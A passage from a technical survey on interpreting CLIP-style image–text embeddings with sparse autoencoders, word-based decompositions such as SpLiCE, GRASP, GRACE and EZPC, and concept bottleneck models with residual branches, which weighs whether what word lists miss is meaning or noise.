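The features they found include "smile", "trio" for groups of three, lights in darkness, and "germany". When they strengthened the "germany" feature in the vector for an Irish police car, the second-closest match became a German police car. One version of their SAE rebuilt CLIP's vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, but a typical image activated about 1,050 features. The original vector has only 768 numbers, so a reader would have to concentrate on the strongest features.

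Only 140 of the 6,144 features passed every test for matching an entry in SpLiCE's word list. This might support premise 1, but Zaigrajew and colleagues warn against firm conclusions because the list contains many meaningless words and near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu".

Researchers can also reintroduce language when they select features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses an SAE on CLIP to avoid relying on concepts written by people or language models. A language model then labels the features and gives high scores only to those that are easy to identify, useful for the task and free of shortcuts, so a feature that nobody can describe would probably not be selected.

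### Where learned dictionaries fall short

SAEs don't reliably learn rare concepts, which are also the ones most likely to be missing from a word list. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. They paired up the most similar features from different runs and found an average similarity of 0.16. For the 512 most heavily used features, which account for about 99% of the activity, it was 0.92. Common features such as "red" and "two women" therefore turned up reliably. Rare ones such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" did not, whereas a word list that includes "yak" always has a dimension for yaks.

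This instability may depend on the method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies sparse coding, a different way to learn a dictionary, to CLIP embeddings. The basic version scored 0.84 on one measure of agreement between runs, but its dictionary contained 9,270 duplicates. The full method reduced these to one and scored 0.78. These results are encouraging, but they can't be compared directly with the SigLIP 2 scores because the models and measures are too different.

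Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that almost all features responded either to images or to text, in CLIP as well as in three other models. They explain that this can happen even to a direction whose meaning is common to both. If images consistently score a little higher on it than texts do, the rule that keeps the strongest features selects it mostly for images. Qin and colleagues applied the same measure to Sparse CLIP and found that most of its features respond to both. This seems to be an advantage of learning the dimensions during CLIP's training, where an image and its caption have to share active dimensions to match.

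Learning the dimensions does not guarantee wider coverage than a word list. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs have limited concept coverage and suggests this may be related to feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one. For example, a dictionary might have features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics.

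A learned feature can also combine things that don't belong together. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give the example of a park bench feature that also responds to the grass. Working with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, they group neighbouring, related parts of an image and encourage each feature to cover a whole group. In one layer, this raised the average overlap between features and coherent regions from 0.516 to 0.594. They expect the method to help with relations and abstract concepts too, since "throwing" is visible in the body's position and "happy" in the face. That is plausible for these two examples, but the mood of a landscape usually depends on the whole picture.

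## The case for keeping the words and adding what they miss

A third option, besides fixed word lists and learned dimensions, is to keep the words and add something to capture what they miss. Chen and colleagues suggested doing this by combining STAIR's words with a dense embedding.

Kim and colleagues built such a system in 2026, but for nearly the opposite reason. Chen and colleagues wanted the dense embedding to supply the high-level meaning that words miss. Kim and colleagues think a dense embedding already captures the overall meaning but blurs details such as particular objects and attributes, so they use words to restore them. Both could be right, but evidence that words help with details would not show that a dense embedding captures themes or moods.

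### A small vocabulary beside a dense embedding

Kim and colleagues' system, GRASP, takes its vocabulary from the image collection it will search:

1. A language model reads each image's captions and lists what they describe as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, leaning on, fence".
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar phrases, about ten to a cluster.
3. The language model deletes phrases with no clear meaning and merges those that are fully interchangeable.

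The remaining vocabulary has 4,046 entries for Flickr30K and 9,771 for COCO, compared with 30,522 in the BERT vocabulary that STAIR uses. The triplets seem mostly accurate, since a separate model classified only 1.5% of them as contradicting their captions.

GRASP then adds a sparse head to an existing dense model. As in STAIR, the head scores every vocabulary entry at every position in the image or caption and keeps each entry's highest score. Unlike STAIR, GRASP already has a list of the entries that apply to each training image and caption, and a grounding loss penalises the head for missing any of them or activating others. This keeps the dimensions tied to their labels throughout training and makes the vectors much sparser. An image activates 4.6% of the Flickr30K entries (about 190) with the grounding loss and 40% without it.

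The final score for a caption and an image is

score = dense similarity + 0.1 × sparse similarity.

In an invented example, two images have dense similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 to a query, and sparse similarities of 0.2 and 0.6. Their final scores are 0.64 and 0.66, so adding the words moves the second image into first place. If both similarities are cosines, the words cannot overcome a dense lead of more than 0.1, because the sparse similarity lies between 0 and 1. The words therefore mostly affect the order of images whose dense similarities are close.

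The table shows R@1 for finding images by caption. ALBEF and BLIP are the two dense models that Kim and colleagues started from.

| Test | Ordinary dense model | GRASP, words only | GRASP, dense only | GRASP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 79.65 | 26.10 | 79.75 | 80.81 |
| ALBEF, COCO | 54.65 | 10.61 | 54.49 | 55.47 |
| BLIP, Flickr30K | 83.35 | 30.79 | 83.17 | 83.95 |
| BLIP, COCO | 58.95 | 13.63 | 58.80 | 59.40 |

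The gains over the ordinary dense model are small, between 0.45 and 1.16 points, but they appear in all four tests. The words alone are poor at finding images, so to produce these gains they must contain some information that the dense score misses or underweights.

A better word branch does not necessarily help more. Kim and colleagues put a STAIR-style head on ALBEF. The head reached 74.98% on Flickr30K by itself, but adding its score to the dense score gave 79.61%, no better than the dense model alone. Perhaps a word branch trained to match images with captions makes the same mistakes as the dense branch.

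They also report that the jointly trained model of Song, Lee and colleagues did worse with both branches than with its dense branch alone. That comparison may be unfair. In all four tests, the model's combined score is almost identical to its words-only score, which suggests that the word similarities outweighed the dense ones. Giving the words less weight might have produced a gain there too.

GRASP's vocabulary includes relations, but they contribute little. With ALBEF on Flickr30K, adding relations to an entity-only version raised the score by just 0.15 points from 80.66%, even though relations make up more than a quarter of the full vocabulary. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that words help with details, and gives little reason to think that this combination captures relations. They did not test themes or moods.

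### GRACE: preserving similarities instead of copying vectors

Peirone and colleagues describe an image or video entirely in words, as SpLiCE does, but ask less of the reconstruction. Their method, GRACE, learns one procedure for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each image:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between the image's vector z and the text vector c_j of every word. These similarities are the evidence.
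2. A small network reads z and gives every word a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the word's evidence.
3. A softmax with a temperature of 0.05 turns the results into weights w_j that add up to 1.
4. GRACE adds up the weighted word vectors and rotates the sum, which gives the reconstruction z̃ = (Σ_j w_j c_j) Q. The matrix Q is a learned rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection).

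The gate is there because synonyms all match the same picture. With invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words, the calculation looks like this:

| | "dog" | "puppy" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gate | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gated evidence | 0.30 | 0.058 | 0.225 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Without the gate, "puppy" would get a weight of 0.37, more than twice that of "beach", while adding almost nothing to the description.

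The rotation deals with the modality gap. SpLiCE subtracts one average from the image vectors and another from the word vectors, whereas GRACE rotates all the word vectors together towards the region where the image vectors lie. Rotation preserves the similarity between any two words, so "dog" stays as close to "puppy" as before. Peirone and colleagues compared rotation with other transformations on video. The first column of figures shows how often the reconstruction led to the same choice among five clips as the original embedding, and the second shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the weights and human ratings of similarity.

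| Transformation of the word vectors | Same choice as the original (%) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Rotation | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 79.9 | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 80.4 | 47.9 |

A more flexible transformation gives a better reconstruction but makes the weights less meaningful. It can apparently make up for badly chosen words, so the weights don't have to describe the input as well. Restricting the transformation to a rotation is a reasonable compromise.

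GRACE's main loss has two parts. One is a contrastive loss that makes each reconstruction more similar to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. The other compares similarities between pairs of inputs:

Σ_{i,k} (cos(z̃_i, z̃_k) − cos(z_i, z_k))².

If two beach photographs have a similarity of 0.7 and their reconstructions have a similarity of 0.9, that pair adds 0.04 to the sum. This term doesn't penalise reconstructions for differing from their originals, as long as the similarities among them stay the same. Other terms favour short descriptions and similar words for inputs from the same category.

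Peirone and colleagues chose this looser goal because, they argue, image and text vectors are arranged differently and are not interchangeable, so a weighted sum of text vectors cannot fully rebuild an image vector. This is too strong as a claim about all weighted sums, because after centring, enough word vectors can rebuild any vector exactly, including a meaningless one. But the argument is plausible for a short list of words that fit the picture, which is the case that matters to a reader.

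GRACE keeps the vocabulary but adds nothing to represent what it misses, and retrieval and classification are less accurate with its reconstructions than with the original embeddings. Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may be missing from the vocabulary or hard to put into words, and they call modelling what the vocabulary misses an important direction for future work.

### EZPC: letting the word directions move

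EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (presented at the CVPR conference in 2026), lets the direction for each concept drift away from its text vector. It starts with a matrix Φ whose columns are CLIP's text vectors for phrases such as "a blue body", and learns a matrix A of the same size. For an image vector v and a category vector t, the new score is

(vA) · (tA) = Σ_j (vA)_j (tA)_j.

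Each term of the sum is one concept's contribution to the prediction. If the image and the category "indigo bunting" both score high on "a blue body", that concept contributes a lot.

Training combines a matching loss, which keeps A close to Φ so that the labels still fit, with a reconstruction loss, weighted by λ, which makes the new scores rank categories as CLIP does. Both losses are necessary. When the text vectors were left unchanged, accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet was close to zero. Training with the reconstruction loss alone matched CLIP's accuracy but made the labels less reliable.

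The table compares accuracy when the model chose among both categories used to train EZPC and categories left out of its training. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups, in percent.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 69.3 | 68.2 | 38.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 53.0 | 48.1 | 30.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4 | 46.5 | 7.0 |
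| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2 | 35.2 | 28.2 |

EZPC is also fast, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per image. SpLiCE took 59 times as long as plain CLIP.

These results are weaker evidence for the words than they appear. EZPC has 4,751 concepts, while the CLIP vectors in these tests have 1,024 numbers, so the concept layer has room for the whole dense embedding. A two-dimensional example uses three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If we project an image vector v and a category vector t onto each direction and multiply the two projections, the three products add up to 1.5 times v · t. The ranking of categories is therefore exactly CLIP's, whatever words label the directions.

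*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses random concept directions to test for this problem in a related type of model. If a concept layer built from these meaningless directions can still give accurate predictions, accuracy cannot show that the concepts are meaningful.

The case for EZPC's labels therefore has to rest on other evidence, which is mixed. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.65 between a learned direction and its original text vector, as a sign that the meaning survived. But pairs of different concepts in the original list average 0.69, because CLIP's text vectors all lie in a narrow cone. A similarity of 0.65 is weak evidence that the direction for "a blue body" still represents blue bodies. A more informative test would be whether each direction is closer to its own phrase than to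 the others.

The examples are more encouraging. The images that score highest on "large wings" show birds, and at λ = 1 the top concepts for an indigo bunting include "a vibrant blue color" and "a small songbird". At λ = 100, accuracy is about one point higher, but "a whiptail lizard" comes first and "a radiator cap" is near the top. When a concept's direction can move, it can pick up information unrelated to its label, and a reader can't easily notice.

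The explanations are also less compact than they appear. In an average image, about 490 concepts contribute noticeably, and EZPC displays ten of them. Removing the top ten changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The displayed concepts matter, but most predictions would have been the same without them.

### Adding a residual branch

An older approach puts whatever the words miss in a separate place. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts the category from those scores alone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build one from a finished model such as CLIP, and added a residual branch for cases where the concepts are not enough:

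category scores = g(concept scores) + r(z).

Here g is a simple linear classifier that uses the concepts, z is the whole dense embedding, and r is a second linear classifier. g is trained first and frozen, and then r is trained to correct the remaining errors. Because g is frozen, adding r doesn't change the concept weights, and anyone can switch r off to see what g predicts from the concepts alone.

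On CIFAR-100, a classifier that used the dense CLIP embedding reached 70.1%. With 170 labelled concepts, accuracy was 52.0% without the residual and 68.0% with it. With 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder, it was 60.0% without the residual and 69.1% with it. The residual added less accuracy with the second list, which was more accurate on its own. The recovery is unsurprising, since the residual r has access to the full embedding and could have classified the images well without any concepts.

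The main objection to the middle position is that the residual can change the model's answer without changing the concept scores meant to explain it. Suppose the concepts give "cat" a score of 1.2 and "lynx" a score of 1.0, and the residual adds 0.4 to "lynx". The model then outputs "lynx", even though the concept scores favor "cat". Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that in the extreme, a model could rely completely on the unnamed branch. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise describes reduced faithfulness to the concept layer as the drawback of a residual connection.

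The residual can also make edits less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading data, such as pictures of tables that all included a dog, then deleted the weight on "dog" and rescaled the others. Accuracy for the affected category rose by 9.3 points without the residual and 5.8 with it, presumably because the residual still contained information about dogs. But when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete in a similar experiment, the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also found that a residual did not significantly change how much a model improved when people corrected its concept scores.

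### Measuring the unnamed part

Defenders of the middle position can reply that researchers can at least measure how much a separate branch contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this by comparing predictions with and without the residual on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two sets of predictions mostly agreed when the concept-only model was confident, and the researchers report that the residual changed predictions only to fix mistakes. Still, with the 170 concepts, the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, so nearly a quarter of the final model's correct answers depended on it.

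Debot and Marra propose a general measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. It is the share of inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same when its unnamed branch no longer depends on the input. They compute it by averaging over the values the branch takes across the training data. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%.

They tested several models on CelebA and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the unnamed branch, even in the digit task, where the named concepts contain all the necessary information. Models that combined the concepts with a neural network did not need the branch for that task, and with a penalty for changed predictions they reached high accuracy without relying on it. Models with a linear classifier needed the branch and became very inaccurate when the penalty kept them from using it. When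 a linear classifier judged whether a person in CelebA looked young, the penalty shifted weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair", while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

A low score means that the words leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is a new concept or a combination of named ones. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when a picture shows either a dog or a beach but not both. No linear classifier can compute this from separate scores for "dog" and "beach", so a model with a linear classifier would use its unnamed branch to represent the combination, even though both concepts have names.

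Residual branches help most when the concept list is incomplete. In that case, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports much higher accuracy for models with a residual branch than for models restricted to their concepts. When the list is complete, it reports only a slight advantage over concept-based models.

None of this work measures a word-based search system like GRASP, but Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. With ALBEF on Flickr30K, the full system ranked the right image first for 80.81% of captions, and the words alone did so for 26.10%. The dense branch therefore changed the top result for at least 54.7% of captions, so the independence score is at most 45.3%. For those captions, the active words may describe the chosen image correctly, but they do not explain why it ranked first.

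## Is what a word decomposition loses meaning or noise?

An unnamed branch is worth adding only if the words leave out something useful. Bhalla and colleagues think that what SpLiCE leaves out is mostly noise, in which case a word list needs no supplement. Later measurements make this hard to believe for lists short enough for people to read.

### A poor copy that classifies well

The claim rests on an experiment in which Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's image vectors from dictionaries of 15,000 entries each. One dictionary contained SpLiCE's words and phrases, another contained random directions, and others were learned from COCO. The vectors rebuilt from words were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than those rebuilt from random directions, but they did far better in zero-shot classification.

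With 20 to 35 words per image, SpLiCE's accuracy was close to that of the original vectors on three of four further datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL-10 (ten simple categories) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 (20 everyday categories) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Bhalla and colleagues infer that CLIP's vectors contain both meaning and noise, and that SpLiCE keeps only the meaning. They acknowledge that this noise violates one of their conditions for short word lists to work, which is that CLIP ignores whatever has no meaning.

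Random directions can make moderately good copies, so a copy of that quality doesn't require a meaningful dictionary. With 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for any given vector has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.18 with it, and so captures about 3% of its squared length. Twenty well-chosen random directions with freely fitted weights can capture somewhat over 40%, for a cosine similarity of about 0.65. The Lasso penalty would lower that similarity.

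Classification depends on much less of the vector. Suppose an image of a dog has the vector (0.6, 0.8), where a positive first number means "dog", a negative one means "cat", and the second number doesn't affect the label. A copy made from words might be (1, 0), and a copy made from random directions might be (−0.2, 0.98). The random copy is closer to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 compared with 0.60, but it would be labeled "cat".

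This explains the odd result but doesn't settle what the second number represents. It could be noise, the mood of the picture, or whether the dog is chasing somebody. A test of the category alone gives the same score in each case. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that much of what SpLiCE loses is irrelevant to naming the category, which is weaker than the conclusion Bhalla and colleagues draw.

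Their sample descriptions also make it harder to separate meaning from noise. They give camera orientation and lighting as examples of what has no meaning, but SpLiCE described one COCO photograph with "macro shot" and another with "blackandwhite bw". These words describe the pictures accurately and would be meaningful to a photographer searching for black-and-white close-ups.

Copies made from words may also classify well because the category labels are texts too, so a vector built from text vectors may match them more easily. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method that, like SpLiCE, approximates an image vector with a weighted sum of concept texts. Its copies were half as far from the label vectors as the original image vectors were, which the paper suggests is why they classified better than CLIP. The advantage doesn't seem reliable, since *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot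 Predictions Through Concepts* reports lower accuracy for the same method than for CLIP on all five of its datasets. SpLiCE moves its copies back towards the image vectors, which may reduce the effect. Still, some of the words' lead over random directions could come from their resemblance to the labels.

Two other results from Bhalla and colleagues show that cosine similarity has little to do with good descriptions. When they allowed negative weights, the copies became slightly more similar to the originals, but the words matched human captions less well. When they reduced a vocabulary from 10,000 words to 5,000, the similarity stayed the same but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell, so the extra words evidently helped to tell categories apart.

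They also trained linear classifiers, but these are too insensitive to show much about what a short description leaves out. On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on SpLiCE's output scored 0.95 whether the average description had 3 words or 117, compared with 0.97 for one trained on the dense vectors.

### Why full recovery at 512 words proves little

Bhalla and colleagues also let SpLiCE use 512 words per image, as many as there are numbers in the CLIP vector. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was then 0.552, the same as CLIP's. A dictionary of nonsense could also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that ordinary words can express everything in the embedding that matters for classification.

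This is because SpLiCE's centred word vectors add up to zero. For example, three words in two dimensions could have the centred vectors "dog" = (1, 0), "beach" = (0, 1) and "cake" = (−1, −1). Suppose we want to express the vector (−0.5, 0.3), which could represent anything, including static on a screen.

1. If negative weights were allowed, −0.5 of "dog" plus 0.3 of "beach" would do.
2. Adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't change the sum, because the three vectors cancel out. Adding 1 to each gives 0.5 of "dog", 1.3 of "beach" and 1 of "cake", with no negative weights.
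3. Subtracting 0.5 from each again leaves 0 of "dog", 0.8 of "beach" and 0.5 of "cake". The sum is still (−0.5, 0.3), and two words are enough.

The argument also holds in 512 dimensions if the word vectors span the space, meaning that every vector can be written as a weighted sum of them, with positive or negative weights. This is very likely with 15,000 words. SpLiCE also rescales each centred vector to length 1, so the amounts to add differ from word to word but remain positive.

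Step 3 is a case of Carathéodory's theorem. Any 513 vectors in 512 dimensions are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If a description uses more than 512 words, we can subtract a multiple of such a combination, just large enough to bring one word's weight to zero while the others stay at or above zero. Repeating this leaves at most 512 words without changing the sum.

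A large random dictionary can generally do the same. It fails only if all its directions lie on one side of some plane through the origin. For ten random directions in two dimensions, where the plane is a line, the probability of this is 10/2⁹, or about 2%. For 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions, it is negligible. So random vectors could also recover CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet if each image were allowed 512 of them, but this would not show that they capture the image's meaning.

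The important questions are therefore how few words a description needs and whether those words would give a reader the right idea of the picture. A 512-word description is no shorter than the vector it is supposed to explain.

In practice, the copies with 512 words were not exact. They scored 0.768 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.750 for the original vectors, and 0.474 on MIT States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, compared with 0.469. Exact copies would have scored the same. These small gains are consistent with SpLiCE dropping some real noise, but the similarity between word-based copies and text labels could also explain them.

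### Larger losses in 2026

If a short description lost only noise, accuracy should stay the same or rise slightly. But Peirone and colleagues found large drops when they compared SpLiCE with their own method, GRACE, on CLIP ViT-B/32. The first three columns of figures show R@1 for retrieval and accuracy for classification. The last two show faithfulness, or how often the reconstruction leads to the same answer as the original vector. All figures are percentages.

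| Test | CLIP | SpLiCE | GRACE | SpLiCE, faithfulness | GRACE, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 67.17 | 36.43 | 48.48 | 40.25 | 55.24 |
| Flickr30K, caption to image | 63.60 | 36.83 | 42.84 | 40.50 | 51.77 |
| COCO, image to caption | 51.90 | 32.26 | 41.80 | 38.12 | 54.78 |
| COCO, caption to image | 47.48 | 29.92 | 33.56 | 38.26 | 47.36 |
| ImageNet | 61.92 | 42.91 | 48.04 | 51.33 | 60.15 |
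| Food-101 (dishes) | 80.88 | not given | 62.67 | 51.80 | 66.83 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 63.39 | not given | 32.14 | 26.12 | 41.78 |

SpLiCE loses almost half of CLIP's correct answers on Flickr30K caption retrieval and nearly a third on ImageNet. GRACE loses less but still scores well below CLIP on every test. Word decompositions are better at getting close to the right answer than at identifying it exactly. With SpLiCE, the correct Flickr30K caption was among the top ten for 75% of images, compared with 94% for CLIP.

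The faithfulness scores are more worrying for anyone who wants to use the words as an explanation, because a good explanation of CLIP should reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. On ImageNet, SpLiCE's reconstruction gets a different category from CLIP's original embedding for nearly half of the images. Accuracy falls by only 19 points because many of these changes replace one wrong answer with another or correct one of CLIP's mistakes.

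A substitute for CLIP's vectors can match CLIP's accuracy without being faithful to CLIP. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* introduced EXPLAIN-R, which learns a word-based substitute using concepts taken from automatically generated captions. In the comparison by Peirone and colleagues, who adopted their faithfulness measure from that work, EXPLAIN-R found the right COCO image for 47.42% of captions, nearly the same as CLIP's 47.48%, but agreed with CLIP on only 39.68% of them. The generated captions presumably add information, so the substitute can be right for reasons unrelated to what CLIP encodes.

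The accuracy losses reported for SpLiCE are hard to compare with the much smaller ones that Bhalla and colleagues reported, because we don't know how many words SpLiCE used per image. That number matters a lot, since SpLiCE can apparently match CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet when allowed 512 words. Peirone and colleagues give it only for video, where SpLiCE used about 42 words from a list of 700 in one test and 38 in another. In the first test, where the task is to pick the right clip out of five from different videos, accuracy fell from 84.88% to 79.04%. That task is much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories, so the result is little help in estimating how many words SpLiCE used on ImageNet.

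GRACE has two advantages in this comparison. It was trained on ImageNet, including the category labels, whereas SpLiCE has no training. (Neither method was trained on the other datasets in the table.) GRACE's softmax also never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so every word in the vocabulary contributes. In one test with a 2,139-word video vocabulary, the fifty largest weights made up only 73% of the total. Some of GRACE's lead may therefore come from using more words, and a reader who looks only at the top of its list would miss part of the description.

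### Missing words, short lists or the modality gap

Any loss of meaning could occur because the vocabulary lacks the necessary concepts, the description is too short, or the modality gap makes word vectors poorly suited to building image vectors.

Fine-grained categories provide the best evidence for missing concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports that SpLiCE kept 78% of CLIP's score on scenes, 66% on CIFAR-100 and only 15% on bird species. Scenes have common names like "kitchen", while the names of many bird species are unlikely to be among the most frequent words in web captions. But bird species also look alike, so any loss of precision, whatever caused it, would lower accuracy more on birds.

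A fairer test changes the vocabulary and keeps everything else the same. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE once with 18,490 concepts from ImageNet captions and once with 15,000 from LAION captions:

| Test | ImageNet captions | LAION captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.04 | 47.36 |
| Food-101 | 62.67 | 61.60 |
| Flowers-102 | 32.14 | 25.11 |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 48.48 | 48.24 |
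| COCO, image to caption | 41.80 | 41.32 |

The choice of words lowers scores by 7 points on flower species and by about one point or less on the other tests. Most of GRACE's lead over SpLiCE on ImageNet and in retrieval remains when both use words from LAION, so a better word list can't be the main reason for it. Missing concepts seem to matter for flowers, as they did for ImageNet's animal breeds.

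However, missing names cannot explain SpLiCE's largest loss in the original tests, a 9-point drop in accuracy on VOC 2007. The categories in that dataset, such as dogs, bottles and chairs, all have common names. Many of the photographs show several objects. A short description may mostly cover the most prominent ones, or the Lasso penalty may shrink the smaller weights so much that the wrong object ranks first.

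The effect of length alone is harder to measure. Accuracy rises as SpLiCE uses more words, but this could happen whether the original problem was a short list, a missing concept or badly aligned vectors. By the spanning argument, extra words can make up for anything, even if they don't describe the image. To isolate the effect of length, we would have to check that the added words were true of the image.

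The modality gap has a measurable effect of its own. *SCoCCA* describes the gap as limiting how well concepts can rebuild CLIP's vectors, and aligns the spread of the image and text vectors as well as their averages. Rotating the word vectors in GRACE improved faithfulness on video without adding words to the vocabulary, so at least some of the disagreement with the original embeddings must come from how the two kinds of vectors are arranged.

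How the method chooses its weights also matters. Peirone and colleagues changed EXPLAIN-R to find concepts by comparing CLIP's image vector with the word vectors, instead of taking them from generated captions. Its faithfulness on ImageNet rose from 50.19% to 67.72%, above GRACE's 60.15%. Better methods may therefore recover a fair amount of what SpLiCE loses on ImageNet while still using words.

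### What the leftover part contains

The strongest support for the noise explanation is that Dhimoïla and colleagues could remove single-modality features without harming performance. An image vector evidently contains much information that is not needed to match it with text, such as whether the image is badly cropped. Because of this extra information, correcting the average positions of image and text vectors does not fully remove the mismatch between them. SpLiCE would have trouble expressing the extra information in words and would lose little by dropping it.

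But information can be useful even if captions never mention it. Dhimoïla and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a model needs such image-specific information to do well on image-only tasks. Someone searching for photographs with a similar composition would want to keep it. Whether this part of the vector counts as noise depends on what the embedding is for.

Their result also does not explain the losses in retrieval and classification. Those tests match images with texts. Removing the image-only features did not lower scores, but using SpLiCE's short descriptions lowered them a lot. So the short descriptions must also lose or distort some information that images and texts share.

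Peirone and colleagues suggest that GRACE filters out irrelevant noise too, but this rests on their uneven comparison with human ratings of video similarity.

A more direct approach is to subtract the reconstruction from the original vector and see what a classifier can still find in the remainder. If the remainder is noise, the classifier should find nothing of interest. Nobody seems to have done this for SpLiCE with relations, themes or moods, but Uselis and colleagues ran a similar subtraction test on computer-generated scenes. Every colour and shape in those scenes had a name, yet the remainder still contained information about which colour belonged to which shape. That information is meaning by any ordinary standard.

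## Can combined words express a concept that has no word of its own?

A fixed vocabulary may also lack a word for a concept, but a combination of other words might express it. This works fairly well for some of the four kinds of meaning outside the vocabulary and hardly at all for others.

### Rare and long names

SpLiCE's most successful combination describes the curly-coated retriever, an ImageNet dog breed. Bhalla and colleagues added up the weights over the breed's pictures and found "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together fit a black retriever with a poodle's curls. For digital clocks, they found "lcd display" and "countdown", which distinguish them from clocks with hands.

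These descriptions are easiest to understand if the reader already knows what they describe. The three dog entries would also fit a photograph of a poodle next to a black retriever, and a reader can't tell from the weights that "poodle" refers only to the fur.

Other combinations are harder to interpret. Peirone and colleagues list GRACE's strongest concepts for several ImageNet categories. For oscilloscopes, these are "ultrasound", "heartbeat", "synthesis" and "casio g", and for rickshaws, they are "tokyo", "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery". A reader might guess a rickshaw from "bike" and "fast delivery", but the words for the oscilloscope suggest a hospital.

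A combination of words also has to distinguish a thing from similar things. "Duck" and "river" may describe a red-breasted merganser, but they also describe many other ducks. Adding the category names to SpLiCE's dictionary raised its accuracy on ImageNet, but this was an easy test because the classifier compares each rebuilt vector with text vectors made from the same names. The dictionary therefore nearly contained the answers.

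STAIR has to split long names into pieces, and Chen and colleagues show what this does when the model has to find something in a picture. A map of STAIR's patch scores for "dog" shows where the model detects a dog. For a name with several pieces, they take the average. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Patch | "german" | "shepherd" | "dog" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
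| On the dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| On the grass | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The score for "dog" is thirty times as high on the dog as on the grass, but the average is only 2.4 times as high. In Chen and colleagues' example, the map for "German Shepherd Dog" still highlights the animal, but less precisely than the map for "Dog".

In *V2C-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further and removed every concept that contained a category name. Their concept bottleneck model starts from common English words, joins adjectives to nouns, and uses 200,000 unlabelled images to discard concepts that rarely match anything visible. The top concepts for the brambling, a kind of finch, were "black head", "brown back" and "common bird". For hot pot, they were "hot bowl", "hot dishes" and "red soup".

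On a test with 200 bird species, the model reached 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's dense vectors. Few of these species can have names that are common words, so mixtures of ordinary words evidently can tell them apart. But the mixtures are large. The score for a species is

Σ_j w_j (v · c_j) = v · (Σ_j w_j c_j),

where v is the image vector, c_j is the vector for concept j, and the weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. Each species is therefore represented by a weighted average of concept vectors. With 50 concepts selected for each of 200 species, the average can draw on up to 10,000 concepts, in a space with only 768 dimensions. Training can move such an average in almost any direction, whatever the words mean. "Black head", "brown back" and "common bird" fit many birds, so much of the accuracy probably comes from concepts further down the list.

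### Relations and word order

A list of weighted words can't distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". For a photograph of sheep on a road, taken from a vehicle, STAIR gives "sheep" a weight of 1.74 and "driving" a weight of 1.27, but readers have to infer how the two words are related.

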